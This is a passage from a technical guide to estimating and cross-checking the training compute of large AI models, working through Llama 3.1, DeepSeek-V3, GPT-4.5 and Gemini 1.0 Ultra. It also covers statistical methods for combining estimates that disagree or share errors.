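If both ranges are realistic and the errors are independent, the ratio is below 1 90% of the time, above 1.2 about 5% of the time, and above 1.6 about 1% of the time. A ratio above 1 is a reason to look for a mistake, and a ratio above 1.6 almost certainly means that an estimate or its range is wrong.

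The Llama 3.1 family provides one pair of estimates that passes and one that fails. The hardware-time estimates use the typical utilisation of 39%, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, instead of Meta's measurement, to keep the two methods as separate as possible. The parameter-token estimates have an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for the approximations in the formula. Meta's card lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B model, and about 15 trillion training tokens for each.

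| Model | Parameter-token (FLOP) | Hardware-time (FLOP) | Gap | Agreement ratio | Utilisation needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 14% |

For the largest model, the log gap is 0.053 and the combined log error is 0.121, so the ratio is 0.4 and the pair of estimates passes easily. For the smallest model, the log gap is 0.450 and the pair fails badly.

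Part of the gap between the estimates for the 8B model comes from the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the simple formula and lists 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of training families of models efficiently, lists 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B on the same number of tokens. Most of the difference comes from the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which the simple formula leaves out. With passages of 8,192 tokens, this arithmetic adds about 27% to the 8B model's compute and 8% to the 405B model's, because it grows more slowly with model size than the rest of the arithmetic.

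The larger count reduces the gap to 2.1 and the ratio to 2.7, which still fails the test. Either the 8B model ran at an unusually low utilisation of about 18%, or its chip-hours include work other than pretraining. Meta's card doesn't contain enough information to tell which. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed typical utilisation would have overestimated this model's compute by at least a factor of 2. The 30–50% range describes large runs and may not apply to small models.

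The test's combined error should exclude the error in any input the two estimates share, because that error moves both estimates together and cancels out of the gap. Suppose two analysts each make a hardware-time estimate with error factors of 1.3 for chips, 1.7 for duration and 1.3 for utilisation, which combine to 1.9. Their results are a factor of 2 apart. If all their inputs were independent, the agreement ratio would be 0.8 and the estimates would pass. But if both analysts took the duration and utilisation from the same article, only their chip counts can differ, and the ratio is 1.9. At least one chip count is then much further off than its analyst believes.

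### Tracing each estimate to its sources

To check whether two estimates are independent, the estimator lists the inputs to each and traces every input back to whoever measured, assumed or guessed it. A source shared by both estimates counts only once as evidence.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows why this is necessary, because it seems to offer three methods at once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. It also gives the time used on Nvidia H800 chips and the cost:

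| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These figures are consistent. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000. On the company's 2,048 chips, that takes 54 days, which matches its statement that pretraining took less than two months.

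The parameter-token estimate is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can check the parameter count in the released weights, but the token count comes only from DeepSeek's own report.

The cost-based and hardware-time estimates are one piece of evidence, although people often quote the cost on its own. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so dividing the cost by $2 returns the same chip-hours. An outsider who instead uses $2.12, the central price from Denain and Wu's range, gets 2.63 million hours. This is within 6% of the reported total only because the outsider and DeepSeek assumed similar prices.

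The chip-hours are separate from the token count, but converting them to compute requires a utilisation, which DeepSeek's headline figures do not include. Working backwards, dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds of pretraining gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek trained with a mixture of 8-bit and higher-precision numbers, so the utilisation depends on which peak is used. If the H800's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, as on the H100, the utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak. With the lower 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, it was 23%.

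Putting any of these percentages back into the hardware-time formula returns the parameter-token estimate, so the only test is whether the percentages are plausible. They are, since Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, and Denain and Wu give 15–35% for pretraining on the H800. This test could have caught a large error. If DeepSeek had trained on ten times as many tokens in the same chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their 16-bit peak.

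Denain and Wu's central values, 23% and 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s, reproduce the parameter-token estimate almost exactly. Before treating this match as confirmation, an estimator should check whether Denain and Wu chose their range partly by looking at DeepSeek-V3.

Figures also change as people copy them. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 used "2,788M" chip-hours. Someone had replaced the decimal point in 2.788M with a comma, making the number a thousand times too large. A run of that size would have taken about 155 years on 2,048 chips. The AI system that checked the statement caught this error but wrongly claimed that the $5.6 million cost was a community estimate missing from the technical report. A human annotator had marked the statement as right, but the study's final judgement agreed with the system's.

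An article on Llama 3.1 405B by the technology site Notebookcheck contains two such mistakes. First, it gives 39.3 million chip-hours for the model, which is Meta's total for all three sizes in the family. Using this number raises the hardware-time estimate by 27%, to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The article also mentions 54 days of pretraining, but 39.3 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips would take 100 days. Second, its token count of 16.55 trillion comes from a passage in Meta's paper about the ideal amount of data for a slightly smaller model. Meta used 15.6 trillion. The mistaken count gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the correct detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 only by coincidence, but someone who didn't trace the number might take it for confirmation.

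Exact copies are easier to recognise. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, the page for a repackaged version of the model, has the same table of chip-hours as Meta's model card, so the two pages count as one source.

### Causes of disagreement, in the order to check them

If a pair of estimates fails the test, the estimator can work through the list below. Scope comes first, because estimates with different scopes can both be correct. The next three causes affect the count of operations, and the four after that affect the hardware-time estimate. The last cause produces no gap, so it needs checking even when the estimates agree.

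| Cause | Estimate affected | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Different scope | Either | From a few per cent to a factor of several hundred |
| Total instead of active parameters | Parameter-token, too high | Total ÷ active parameters |
| Repeated data left out | Parameter-token, too low | Number of passes through the data |
| Multiply-adds counted once | Operation count, too low | 2 |
| Sparse peak speed | Hardware-time, too high | 2 |
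| Wrong number format | Hardware-time, either way | 1.5 to 2 on recent chips, about 6 on some older ones |
| Recomputation | Hardware-time, too high | Up to 1.33 |
| Idle chips | Hardware-time, too high | About 1.1 to 1.5 in the Llama 3.1 case |
| One rumour behind two reports | Both, by the same amount | As large as the rumour's own error |

What an estimate includes can matter more than any mistake in the arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3, including the stages after pretraining adds only 5% to the chip-hours. The differences are larger for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which learned partly by imitating the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. *Scaling with Collapse* lists totals of 1.34 × 10^24, 2.46 × 10^24 and 5.80 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. The highest is 4.3 times the lowest, but all three could be right. The middle total appears to add the compute used to run the teacher, and the highest appears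 to add the teacher's own training as well. The gap between those two totals is 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly what the paper lists for Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that it treats the 27B model as the teacher.

The difference can be far larger when a model generates its own training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out self-play would therefore reduce the total by a factor of more than 500. Estimates for language models trained with reinforcement learning can also differ in whether they count the compute used to generate data, though the ratio of generation to training compute is usually much smaller.

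Using total parameters instead of active ones makes the DeepSeek-V3 estimate 18 times too high, at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. We can detect this mistake from the hardware figures, because 2.664 million chip-hours yield only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP even at the H100's 8-bit peak with no idle time.

When a developer trains on the same data more than once, the reported number of tokens may be either the size of the dataset or the total the model processed. If a developer trains four times on a dataset of 3 trillion tokens, the model processes 12 trillion, and an estimate based on the dataset's size is a quarter of the correct value. Multiplying by the number of passes makes the estimate too high if the reported figure already includes them.

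A profiler counts operations as a model runs, but some profilers count each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Epoch AI found that most profilers also gave wrong results for the backward pass, so a profiler's total needs checking against the parameter-token formula.

Some Nvidia chips have double the peak speed when half the numbers in each small group of parameters are zero, because they can skip part of the work. Chip makers' data sheets often list this doubled "sparse" speed, with an asterisk. Epoch AI considers it relevant only to running finished models. Using it to estimate training compute is a mistake that is easy to miss on the H100, because doubling the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s gives about 1,979 × 10^12, which is also its ordinary 8-bit peak. An estimator who finds that number in someone else's calculation can't tell from it alone whether the author assumed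 sparsity or 8-bit training.

An estimator can go wrong even when the developer discloses the number format. DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit numbers for much of its training. An estimator who applied the typical 39% utilisation to the 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s would get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the parameter-token estimate, and an agreement ratio of 2.9. Applying 39% to the 16-bit peak gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and a ratio of 0.4. Typical utilisation figures come mostly from 16-bit training, so they do not apply to a peak twice as high. For older models, the choice is often between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's averages for chips used in 2021, the 16-bit peak is 5.7 times the 32-bit peak.

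Developers can save memory during training by discarding some of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token to the usual 6, or 33%. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body for AI developers, leaves out this extra work because it does not make the model more capable. A hardware-time estimate includes it only if the utilisation figure counts every operation the chips performed, rather than just those the model's design requires. Recomputation can't explain much of the gap for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta didn't use it when training on passages of 8,192 tokens, which made up most of the run.

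Idle chips inflate an estimate in two ways. First, a developer may own more chips than it used. Meta's cluster had 24,576 H100s, but the Llama 3.1 405B run used at most 16,384, so an estimate based on the size of the cluster would be 1.5 times too high. Second, the chips in the run may spend time waiting. For Llama 3.1 405B, idle time could account for most of the 9% gap between the detailed count and the hardware-time figure. For most purposes, gaps this small are not worth pursuing. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and when outsiders have to guess utilisation, the guess adds far more uncertainty than these gaps do.

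Several of these causes can act together. A gap of 4 may come from using a sparse peak speed and the wrong number format. Similarly, counting multiply-adds once and forgetting that half the data repeats both make the parameter-token estimate too low. Errors can also cancel. An estimate that uses total parameters and ignores repeated data may end up near the right answer by luck, so it is worth checking the inputs of at least one pair that passes.

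When two estimates rely on the same rumour, the agreement ratio is close to zero and the estimates look more reliable than they are. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, for example, depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Two analysts who use those reports will get similar estimates whether or not the reports are true. The problem can also affect estimates for other models. Inflection gave the compute of Inflection-2.5 only as a share of GPT-4's, so an estimate for Inflection-2.5 can't help confirm one for GPT-4. Sources that agree on an unusually precise detail, such as an exact chip count that the developer never announced, probably have a common origin.

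### GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or training data, and estimates of its compute differ widely. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from benchmark scores. Its September 2025 article on GPT-5's training compute gives only a cost for GPT-4.5. The main text mentions around $200 million for pretraining, while a note gives a cost slightly below the roughly $500 million xAI spent on training Grok 4.

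At $2.12 per chip-hour, 39% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak, $200 million buys 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.3 × 10^26. The hardware-time figure derived earlier from Epoch AI's assumptions about cluster size and run length, 2.5 × 10^26, lies between them. These are not three separate confirmations, because Epoch AI's fuller cost estimate for GPT-4.5 used the same cluster size and run length as the hardware-time figure, and the article supports its $200 million only by comparison with Grok 4.

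The hardware-time figure is 3.9 times the benchmark-based one. With uncertainty factors of 2.1 and 5, the agreement ratio is 0.8, so the pair passes, mainly because the benchmark method is imprecise. Two estimates with these factors could be nearly six times apart and still pass. If OpenAI trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the hardware-time figure doubles, the gap grows to a factor of 7.8 and the agreement ratio rises to 1.2.

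The benchmark method tends to overestimate compute, because newer models usually perform better than reference models trained with the same amount. GPT-4.5 seems to have performed worse than reference models would have with its compute, which would make its benchmark estimate too low. This can explain the gap without any of the arithmetic errors in the checklist. Epoch AI notes that the models with the most training compute have not always been the best performers.

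The fitted curves are also least reliable for a model like this. The largest model in Epoch AI's leave-one-out test of the method used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the hardware-time figure is more than six times that. High scores make the estimate more sensitive to small score changes, because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. At a score of 90%, a change of one percentage point moves the estimate nearly three times as far on the log scale as it does at 50%.

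Other entries in Epoch AI's list also suggest that 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is too low for GPT-4.5. The note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, yet the list's figure for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times its figure for GPT-4.5. The choice of estimate also affects the comparison with GPT-5: if GPT-4.5 used exactly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 would exceed it in roughly one in five draws of the earlier simulation, instead of one in a hundred. For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence is the better guide because it concerns the training run itself, although it is second-hand and uncertain by a factor of 2.

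## Combining the estimates into one figure

For GPT-4.5, the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four, but a database entry or a chart has room for only one number. The estimator can keep one estimate and drop the other, average them, or build a single distribution from both. The right choice depends on how precise the estimates are, whether they share errors, and how likely one of them is to be simply wrong.

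This invented example shows the effect of each choice. A hardware-time estimate puts a model's training compute at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 3, and a benchmark-based estimate puts it at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 5. The two estimates have an agreement ratio of 0.5, so they are compatible.

| Method | Central figure (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
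| Keep the hardware-time estimate | 8.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 | One estimate is much better documented |
| Geometric mean | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 | The estimates are about equally precise |
| Weights based on precision, independent errors | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Both are sound but one is more precise |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26 | Both are sound but share some errors |
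| Equal mixture of the two distributions | 5.4 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 | One is probably wrong, and nobody knows which |

The central figures are all within a factor of 1.7 of one another. The intervals differ more in width. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound ranges from 6 for the narrowest interval to 24 for the widest. For this model, the choice of method affects the stated uncertainty more than the central figure.

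### Keeping one estimate or taking a simple average

If one estimate is far more precise than the other, combining them is hardly worth the effort. Epoch AI bases its figure for Llama 3.1 405B on the parameter and token counts alone. Combining it with the hardware-time estimate, using the earlier uncertainty factors of 1.1 and 1.3, would raise the figure by about 1% and reduce its uncertainty factor from 1.10 to 1.09. In general, if the log of one uncertainty factor is three times the log of the other, the less precise estimate gets a tenth of the weight and narrows the interval by only 5% on the log scale.

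A known bias in one method is another reason to keep only one estimate. Cottier and colleagues recommend calculating training costs from purchase prices wherever possible, because rental prices gave results about twice as high and developers of the largest models usually own their chips or negotiate private prices. The geometric mean of the two results would have kept half of the rental method's bias on a log scale.

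The same researchers did take a geometric mean for the cost of Google's TPU chips. They estimated that a TPU v4 cost $2,203 to manufacture, but this figure was probably too low because it left out research and development. Comparing the chip with similar ones on the market gave $12,119, which was probably too high because market prices include the seller's markup. The true cost probably lies between these figures, and their geometric mean is about $5,200.

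Averaging doesn't help if both estimates are wrong in the same direction. For BLOOM, the geometric mean of the two cost estimates is $1.3 million, close to the actual cost of roughly $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, the geometric mean is $1.0 million, but the cost inferred from the training log was $1.98 million. Both estimates were too low, so the higher one, $1.5 million, was closer than the average.

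A simple geometric mean of two independent estimates is more precise than the better estimate alone only if the log of the worse estimate's error factor is less than 1.7 times the log of the better estimate's. If the better estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, the other has to be within a factor of about 6.7. The benchmark-based estimate for the invented model meets this condition, and the geometric mean is accurate to within a factor of 2.6.

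With three or more estimates, the median is safer if one may be badly wrong, because it stays the same however extreme the highest or lowest value is. It therefore suits Epoch AI's benchmark method, which produces a separate estimate from each test. With only two estimates, the median of the logs equals their mean, so it offers no protection against a bad estimate.

### Weighting by precision

The usual way to average measurements of unequal precision is inverse-variance weighting. Each measurement gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation.

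Let x₁ and x₂ be the base-10 logs of two independent estimates, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. If the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, the average and its variance are:

x = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

s² = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂²

The best weight makes the variance as small as possible. The derivative of s² with respect to w is 2w s₁² − 2(1 − w) s₂², and setting it to zero gives:

w = s₂² ÷ (s₁² + s₂²)

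This is the same as making each weight proportional to 1/s². Putting w back into the formula for the variance gives 1/s² = 1/s₁² + 1/s₂². The logs of the uncertainty factors can again replace the standard deviations, and the rule extends to any number of independent estimates:

1 ÷ (log F)² = 1 ÷ (log F₁)² + 1 ÷ (log F₂)² + …

For the invented model, the logs of the estimates are 25.90 and 25.48, and the logs of their factors are 0.477 and 0.699. The weights are proportional to one divided by the square of each factor's log, which is 4.39 for the hardware-time estimate and 2.05 for the benchmark-based one, so they are 68% and 32%. The weighted average of the logs is 25.77, which corresponds to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The log of the combined factor is 1 ÷ √(4.39 + 2.05) = 0.394, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5.

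Multiplying the two bell curves together gives the same answer. The product is high only where both curves are fairly high, so it is narrower than either one. The method assumes that both estimates are sound and that neither has a known bias, so the estimator has to correct any known bias first. For example, if the invented model is two to four times as efficient as the benchmark method's reference models, the correction described earlier lowers the benchmark-based estimate to 1.1 × 10^25 and the combined figure from 5.9 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25.

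The weights are also wrong if the uncertainty factors are wrong. If an estimator mistakes the benchmark method's average error, a factor of 2.2, for its uncertainty factor, the benchmark-based estimate gets 66% of the weight instead of 32%. The combined estimate is then 4.2 × 10^25 within a factor of 1.9, which is lower and appears more certain.

Averaging in FLOP rather than in logs introduces a different error. Suppose two estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 are equally reliable, each with a standard error of 50%. The standard errors are then 4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, so the lower estimate looks more precise and gets seven times the weight. The average is 3.6 × 10^25, well below the geometric mean of 4.9 × 10^25. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, warns of this kind of bias, which can arise when the stated errors depend on the measured values. Averaging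 in logs avoids it because a 50% error is the same size whatever the estimate.

### Estimates that share errors

Two estimates that share an input tend to be wrong in the same direction, so treating them as independent makes the combined estimate look too certain. In *How to Combine Correlated Estimates of a Single Physical Quantity*, Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford (1988) worked out a method for such cases. They had measured the lifetime of a subatomic particle in four ways, using overlapping sets of events.

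If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the weighted average gains a term:

s² = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + 2w(1 − w) ρ s₁ s₂

Setting the derivative to zero now gives:

w = (s₂² − ρ s₁ s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂)

s² = s₁² s₂² (1 − ρ²) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂)

As before, the logs of the uncertainty factors can replace the standard deviations. For the invented model, the results are:

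| Correlation | Weight of benchmark-based estimate | Combined figure (FLOP) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.8 × 10^25 | 2.9 |
| 0.68 | 0% | 8.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | −21% | 9.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | −63% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark-based estimate adds almost nothing, since the hardware-time estimate alone is within a factor of 3. The less precise estimate adds nothing when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.68. Lyons and his co-authors give the example of a second measurement that uses the same data as the first but with extra noise. It is best ignored, because it contains all of the first measurement's errors plus some of its own.

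When the correlation is above 0.68, the less precise estimate gets a negative weight, and the combined figure is higher than both estimates. This makes sense if the correlation is exactly right, because two strongly correlated estimates are probably on the same side of the truth, with the more precise one closer to it. The best guess therefore lies beyond the more precise one. But Lyons and colleagues warn that when weights are large and of opposite sign, even slight mistakes in the errors or correlations can put the answer far from the true value. For training compute, the correlation is usually a guess, so when the formula gives a negative weight, it is better to set it to zero and use the more precise estimate alone.

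The correlation is easier to judge as a shared error. If both estimates contain the same error, with an uncertainty factor of F_shared, then:

ρ = (log F_shared)² ÷ (log F₁ × log F₂)

For the invented model, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two estimates share an error of a factor of 2.6, which is nearly all of the hardware-time estimate's uncertainty. Two methods this different would rarely share that much error. They could if the estimator didn't know how long the run lasted and chose a duration that made the total fit the model's benchmark scores.

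If it is clear which inputs the estimates share, the estimator can combine them without using correlations. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of measurements in that field, describes a method for averaging results with a common error by using only their separate errors, then including the common error in the average's uncertainty. Suppose two hardware-time estimates have separate chip counts, each within a factor of 1.3, but take the duration (within a factor of 1.7) and utilisation (1.3) from the same article. Averaging reduces the chip-count error to a factor of 1.2. Including the shared errors gives a total factor of 1.86, only slightly better than the 1.91 of either estimate alone. Treating the estimates as independent would have given 1.58.

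Lyons and Chapon (2017) advise going back to the original data where possible instead of combining finished results. For training compute, that means combining the evidence on each input, such as the chip count, and then calculating the total once.

Simulation works when the connections between estimates are too complicated for a formula. Lyons and colleagues created 100 artificial experiments, analysed each in all four ways, and measured how the results varied together. Someone estimating compute can do the same by drawing the shared inputs once per round, calculating both estimates from them, and measuring the correlation between the logs of the two estimates across rounds.

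### Using one estimate as a bound

Averaging an upper or lower limit with an estimate is a mistake. For example, knowing that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP is no reason to reduce an estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The notes on Grok-3 in *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large models, contain both kinds of evidence. The main estimate, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, draws on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. xAI also said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used about 15 times as much as Grok-2. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, these statements put Grok-3 above 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the main estimate. This lower limit is uncertain because the GPT-4 estimate is uncertain.

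A simulation can include an uncertain limit. For example, the developer of the invented model might state that it used more compute than its predecessor, which a separate estimate puts at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 2. In each round, the program draws a value for each model and discards the pair if the newer model's value is lower. This raises the median from 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the result of the independent combination, to 7.1 × 10^25, with a 90% interval of 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. The bottom of the interval rises by half, but the top rises by only about a tenth.

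Sometimes the evidence supports only a lower limit. Epoch AI places OpenAI's video model Sora above 10^25 FLOP without giving a central figure, because Sora's output is better than that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI has more computing power than Meta. That limit is enough to classify the model, but inventing a central figure to average with other evidence would suggest more knowledge than the evidence provides.

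### When the estimates conflict

A serious weakness of inverse-variance weighting is that the combined uncertainty depends only on the stated errors, not on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose the benchmark method had given 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model instead of 3 × 10^25. The agreement ratio would be 1.7, a sign that something is wrong, but the formula would still give an uncertainty factor of 2.5. The combined figure would be 2.8 × 10^25, with a 90% interval of 1.1 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25, which contains neither of the estimates being combined.

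Physicists often respond by widening the interval. The Particle Data Group multiplies the combined error by a scale factor, S, which compares the actual spread of N measurements with the spread their stated errors would predict:

S = √( Σ((xᵢ − x)² ÷ sᵢ²) ÷ (N − 1) )

Here x is the weighted average. If S is 1 or less, the error stays as it is. With only two estimates, S is 1.645 times the agreement ratio. It is 0.8 for the original version of the invented model, so that interval needs no widening. For the conflicting version, S is 2.8. Multiplying the log of the combined factor by 2.8 turns a factor of 2.5 into a factor of 12, and the interval becomes 2.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^26. It now includes both estimates but is too wide for most purposes.

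The Particle Data Group reasons that a large spread probably means someone has underestimated an error. Since it doesn't know which error, it enlarges all of them by the same factor. If the spread is very large, it may make an educated guess at the error or not use the average. For some particles, it gives only a range that probably contains the true value. This is also a reasonable option for a model with two compute estimates that can't be reconciled.

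The scale factor is unreliable when there are few estimates. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, describe a Bayesian version that treats the common scale as unknown. It multiplies S by √((N − 1) ÷ (N − 3)), so it needs at least four measurements. With four, the error becomes 1.7 times as large. Most models have two or three estimates, whose spread is weak evidence of how large the errors are.

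Widening the error also doesn't move the central figure, which is a problem if one estimate is far off. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, then added an outlier at 1.5 with a stated error a third as large as the others'. The ordinary weighted average moved to 1.166, with an error of 0.019. The scale factor increased the error to 0.054, but the average was still off by three times that amount.

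Their preferred method treats every stated error as the smallest the real error could be. This gives each measurement's distribution longer tails, so a distant value affects the average less. In the same test, it gave 1.018 with an error of 0.047. However, for consistent data, it gave an error about twice that of the ordinary method. Erler and Ferro-Hernandez (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose another way to allow for unknown errors.

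These methods can reduce an outlier's influence only if there are enough other measurements to identify it. With two equally precise estimates, you can't tell from the numbers alone which is wrong. Even with more estimates, the majority may be wrong. The Particle Data Group cites work by the physicist Barry Taylor showing that this is "not infrequent", and that choosing which data to include matters more than choosing a formula. The danger is greater for training compute, because several matching estimates may all be based on the same rumour.

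### Rival accounts of the same run

Averaging suits noisy measurements of the same quantity. A model's scores on 20 benchmarks, for example, give 20 imperfect estimates of its training compute, and averaging them partly cancels the errors. But when two reports are incompatible, at least one is wrong, and averaging does not correct it. If one article reports that a developer used 20,000 chips and another reports 100,000, the geometric mean is about 45,000, which neither article supports.

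When one source is probably wrong, it is better to mix the distributions than to multiply them. If q is the probability that the first estimate is the sound one, and p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions, the mixture is:

p(x) = q p₁(x) + (1 − q) p₂(x)

In a simulation, the program picks the first estimate with probability q or the second with probability 1 − q, then draws a value from the one it picked. In the combined distribution, a value can be likely even if one estimate assigns it zero probability.

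For the conflicting version of the invented model, with estimates of 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24, an equal mixture has two peaks and a 90% interval of 8.6 × 10^23 to 1.9 × 10^26. The weighted average of 2.8 × 10^25 falls between the peaks, and the true value is less likely to be near it than near either estimate. If the estimator thinks the hardware evidence has an 80% chance of being sound, the median rises to 6.5 × 10^25, and the interval is 1.6 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^26. The interval is still wide because a 90% interval can't leave out a lower estimate that has a 20% chance of being right. In such a case, giving both estimates with their probabilities is more informative than one interval.

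The estimator has to set the probabilities by judging the sources, separately from the uncertainty factors. For example, an anonymous report of exactly 100,000 chips may be false, but inverse-variance weighting would favour it over an estimate based on public benchmark scores because the report is more precise. In a mixture, the estimator can give the report a low probability. If both sources could be wrong, the estimator can add a third, very wide distribution with a small probability.

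A mixture overstates the uncertainty when both estimates are sound. For the original version of the invented model, an equal mixture is uncertain by a factor of about 5, compared with 3 for the hardware-time estimate alone. Adding valid evidence should not make the result that much less certain, so mixtures are best used when there is a specific reason to doubt a source.

For GPT-4.5, it makes sense to keep one estimate or weight the two by precision. Inverse-variance weighting gives 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP within a factor of 2.0. That is only a fifth below the hardware-time estimate, and there is little reason to lower that estimate even this much, since the benchmark-based estimate is probably too low.

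### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or training compute. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate it calculated in a public notebook by combining hardware and benchmark evidence. This case shows how an error in one input can remain in the combined estimate.

Google disclosed little about the hardware. According to its technical report, as quoted by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, training Ultra "used a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators", and Google kept some chips in each group on standby. The notebook's chip count is based on two outside reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have used 14 pods of 4,096 chips, or about 57,000. The news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 for the Gemini effort. That total may have included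 chips for the smaller Gemini models, so it is better read as an upper limit for Ultra.

The two chip counts differ by only a factor of 1.3, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimate, while the duration affects it much more. The notebook's text gives a range of three to six months, but its code uses one to six. An independent reader noticed the mismatch and found that using three to six months in the code raises the hardware estimate from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

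A reader can reproduce both figures by hand. The geometric mean of the two chip counts is about 66,000. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the assumed utilisation in the notebook is 40–60%, with a geometric mean of 49%. At that rate, the chips perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations a month. The geometric mean of one and six months is 2.4 months, and that of three and six months is 4.2 months.

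| | 1–6 months | 3–6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware estimate (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Uncertainty factor | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Combined with benchmarks, equal weights | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| Combined with benchmarks, weighted by precision | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

The uncertainty factors are calculated by treating each range as a 90% interval. The combined figures in the last two rows use benchmark estimates inferred from Epoch AI's result. To lower a hardware estimate of 6 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25, the benchmark estimate must have been about 4.2 × 10^25 if Epoch AI took a geometric mean, or 2.9 × 10^25 if it weighted the estimates by precision with an uncertainty factor of 5 for the benchmarks. Each row combines its benchmark estimate with the hardware estimate for the longer duration.

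Changing the duration raises the hardware estimate and also makes it more precise, which gives it more weight. With precision weights, the benchmark evidence's share of the weight falls from 25% in the first column to 7% in the second, so the combined figure rises by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.3.

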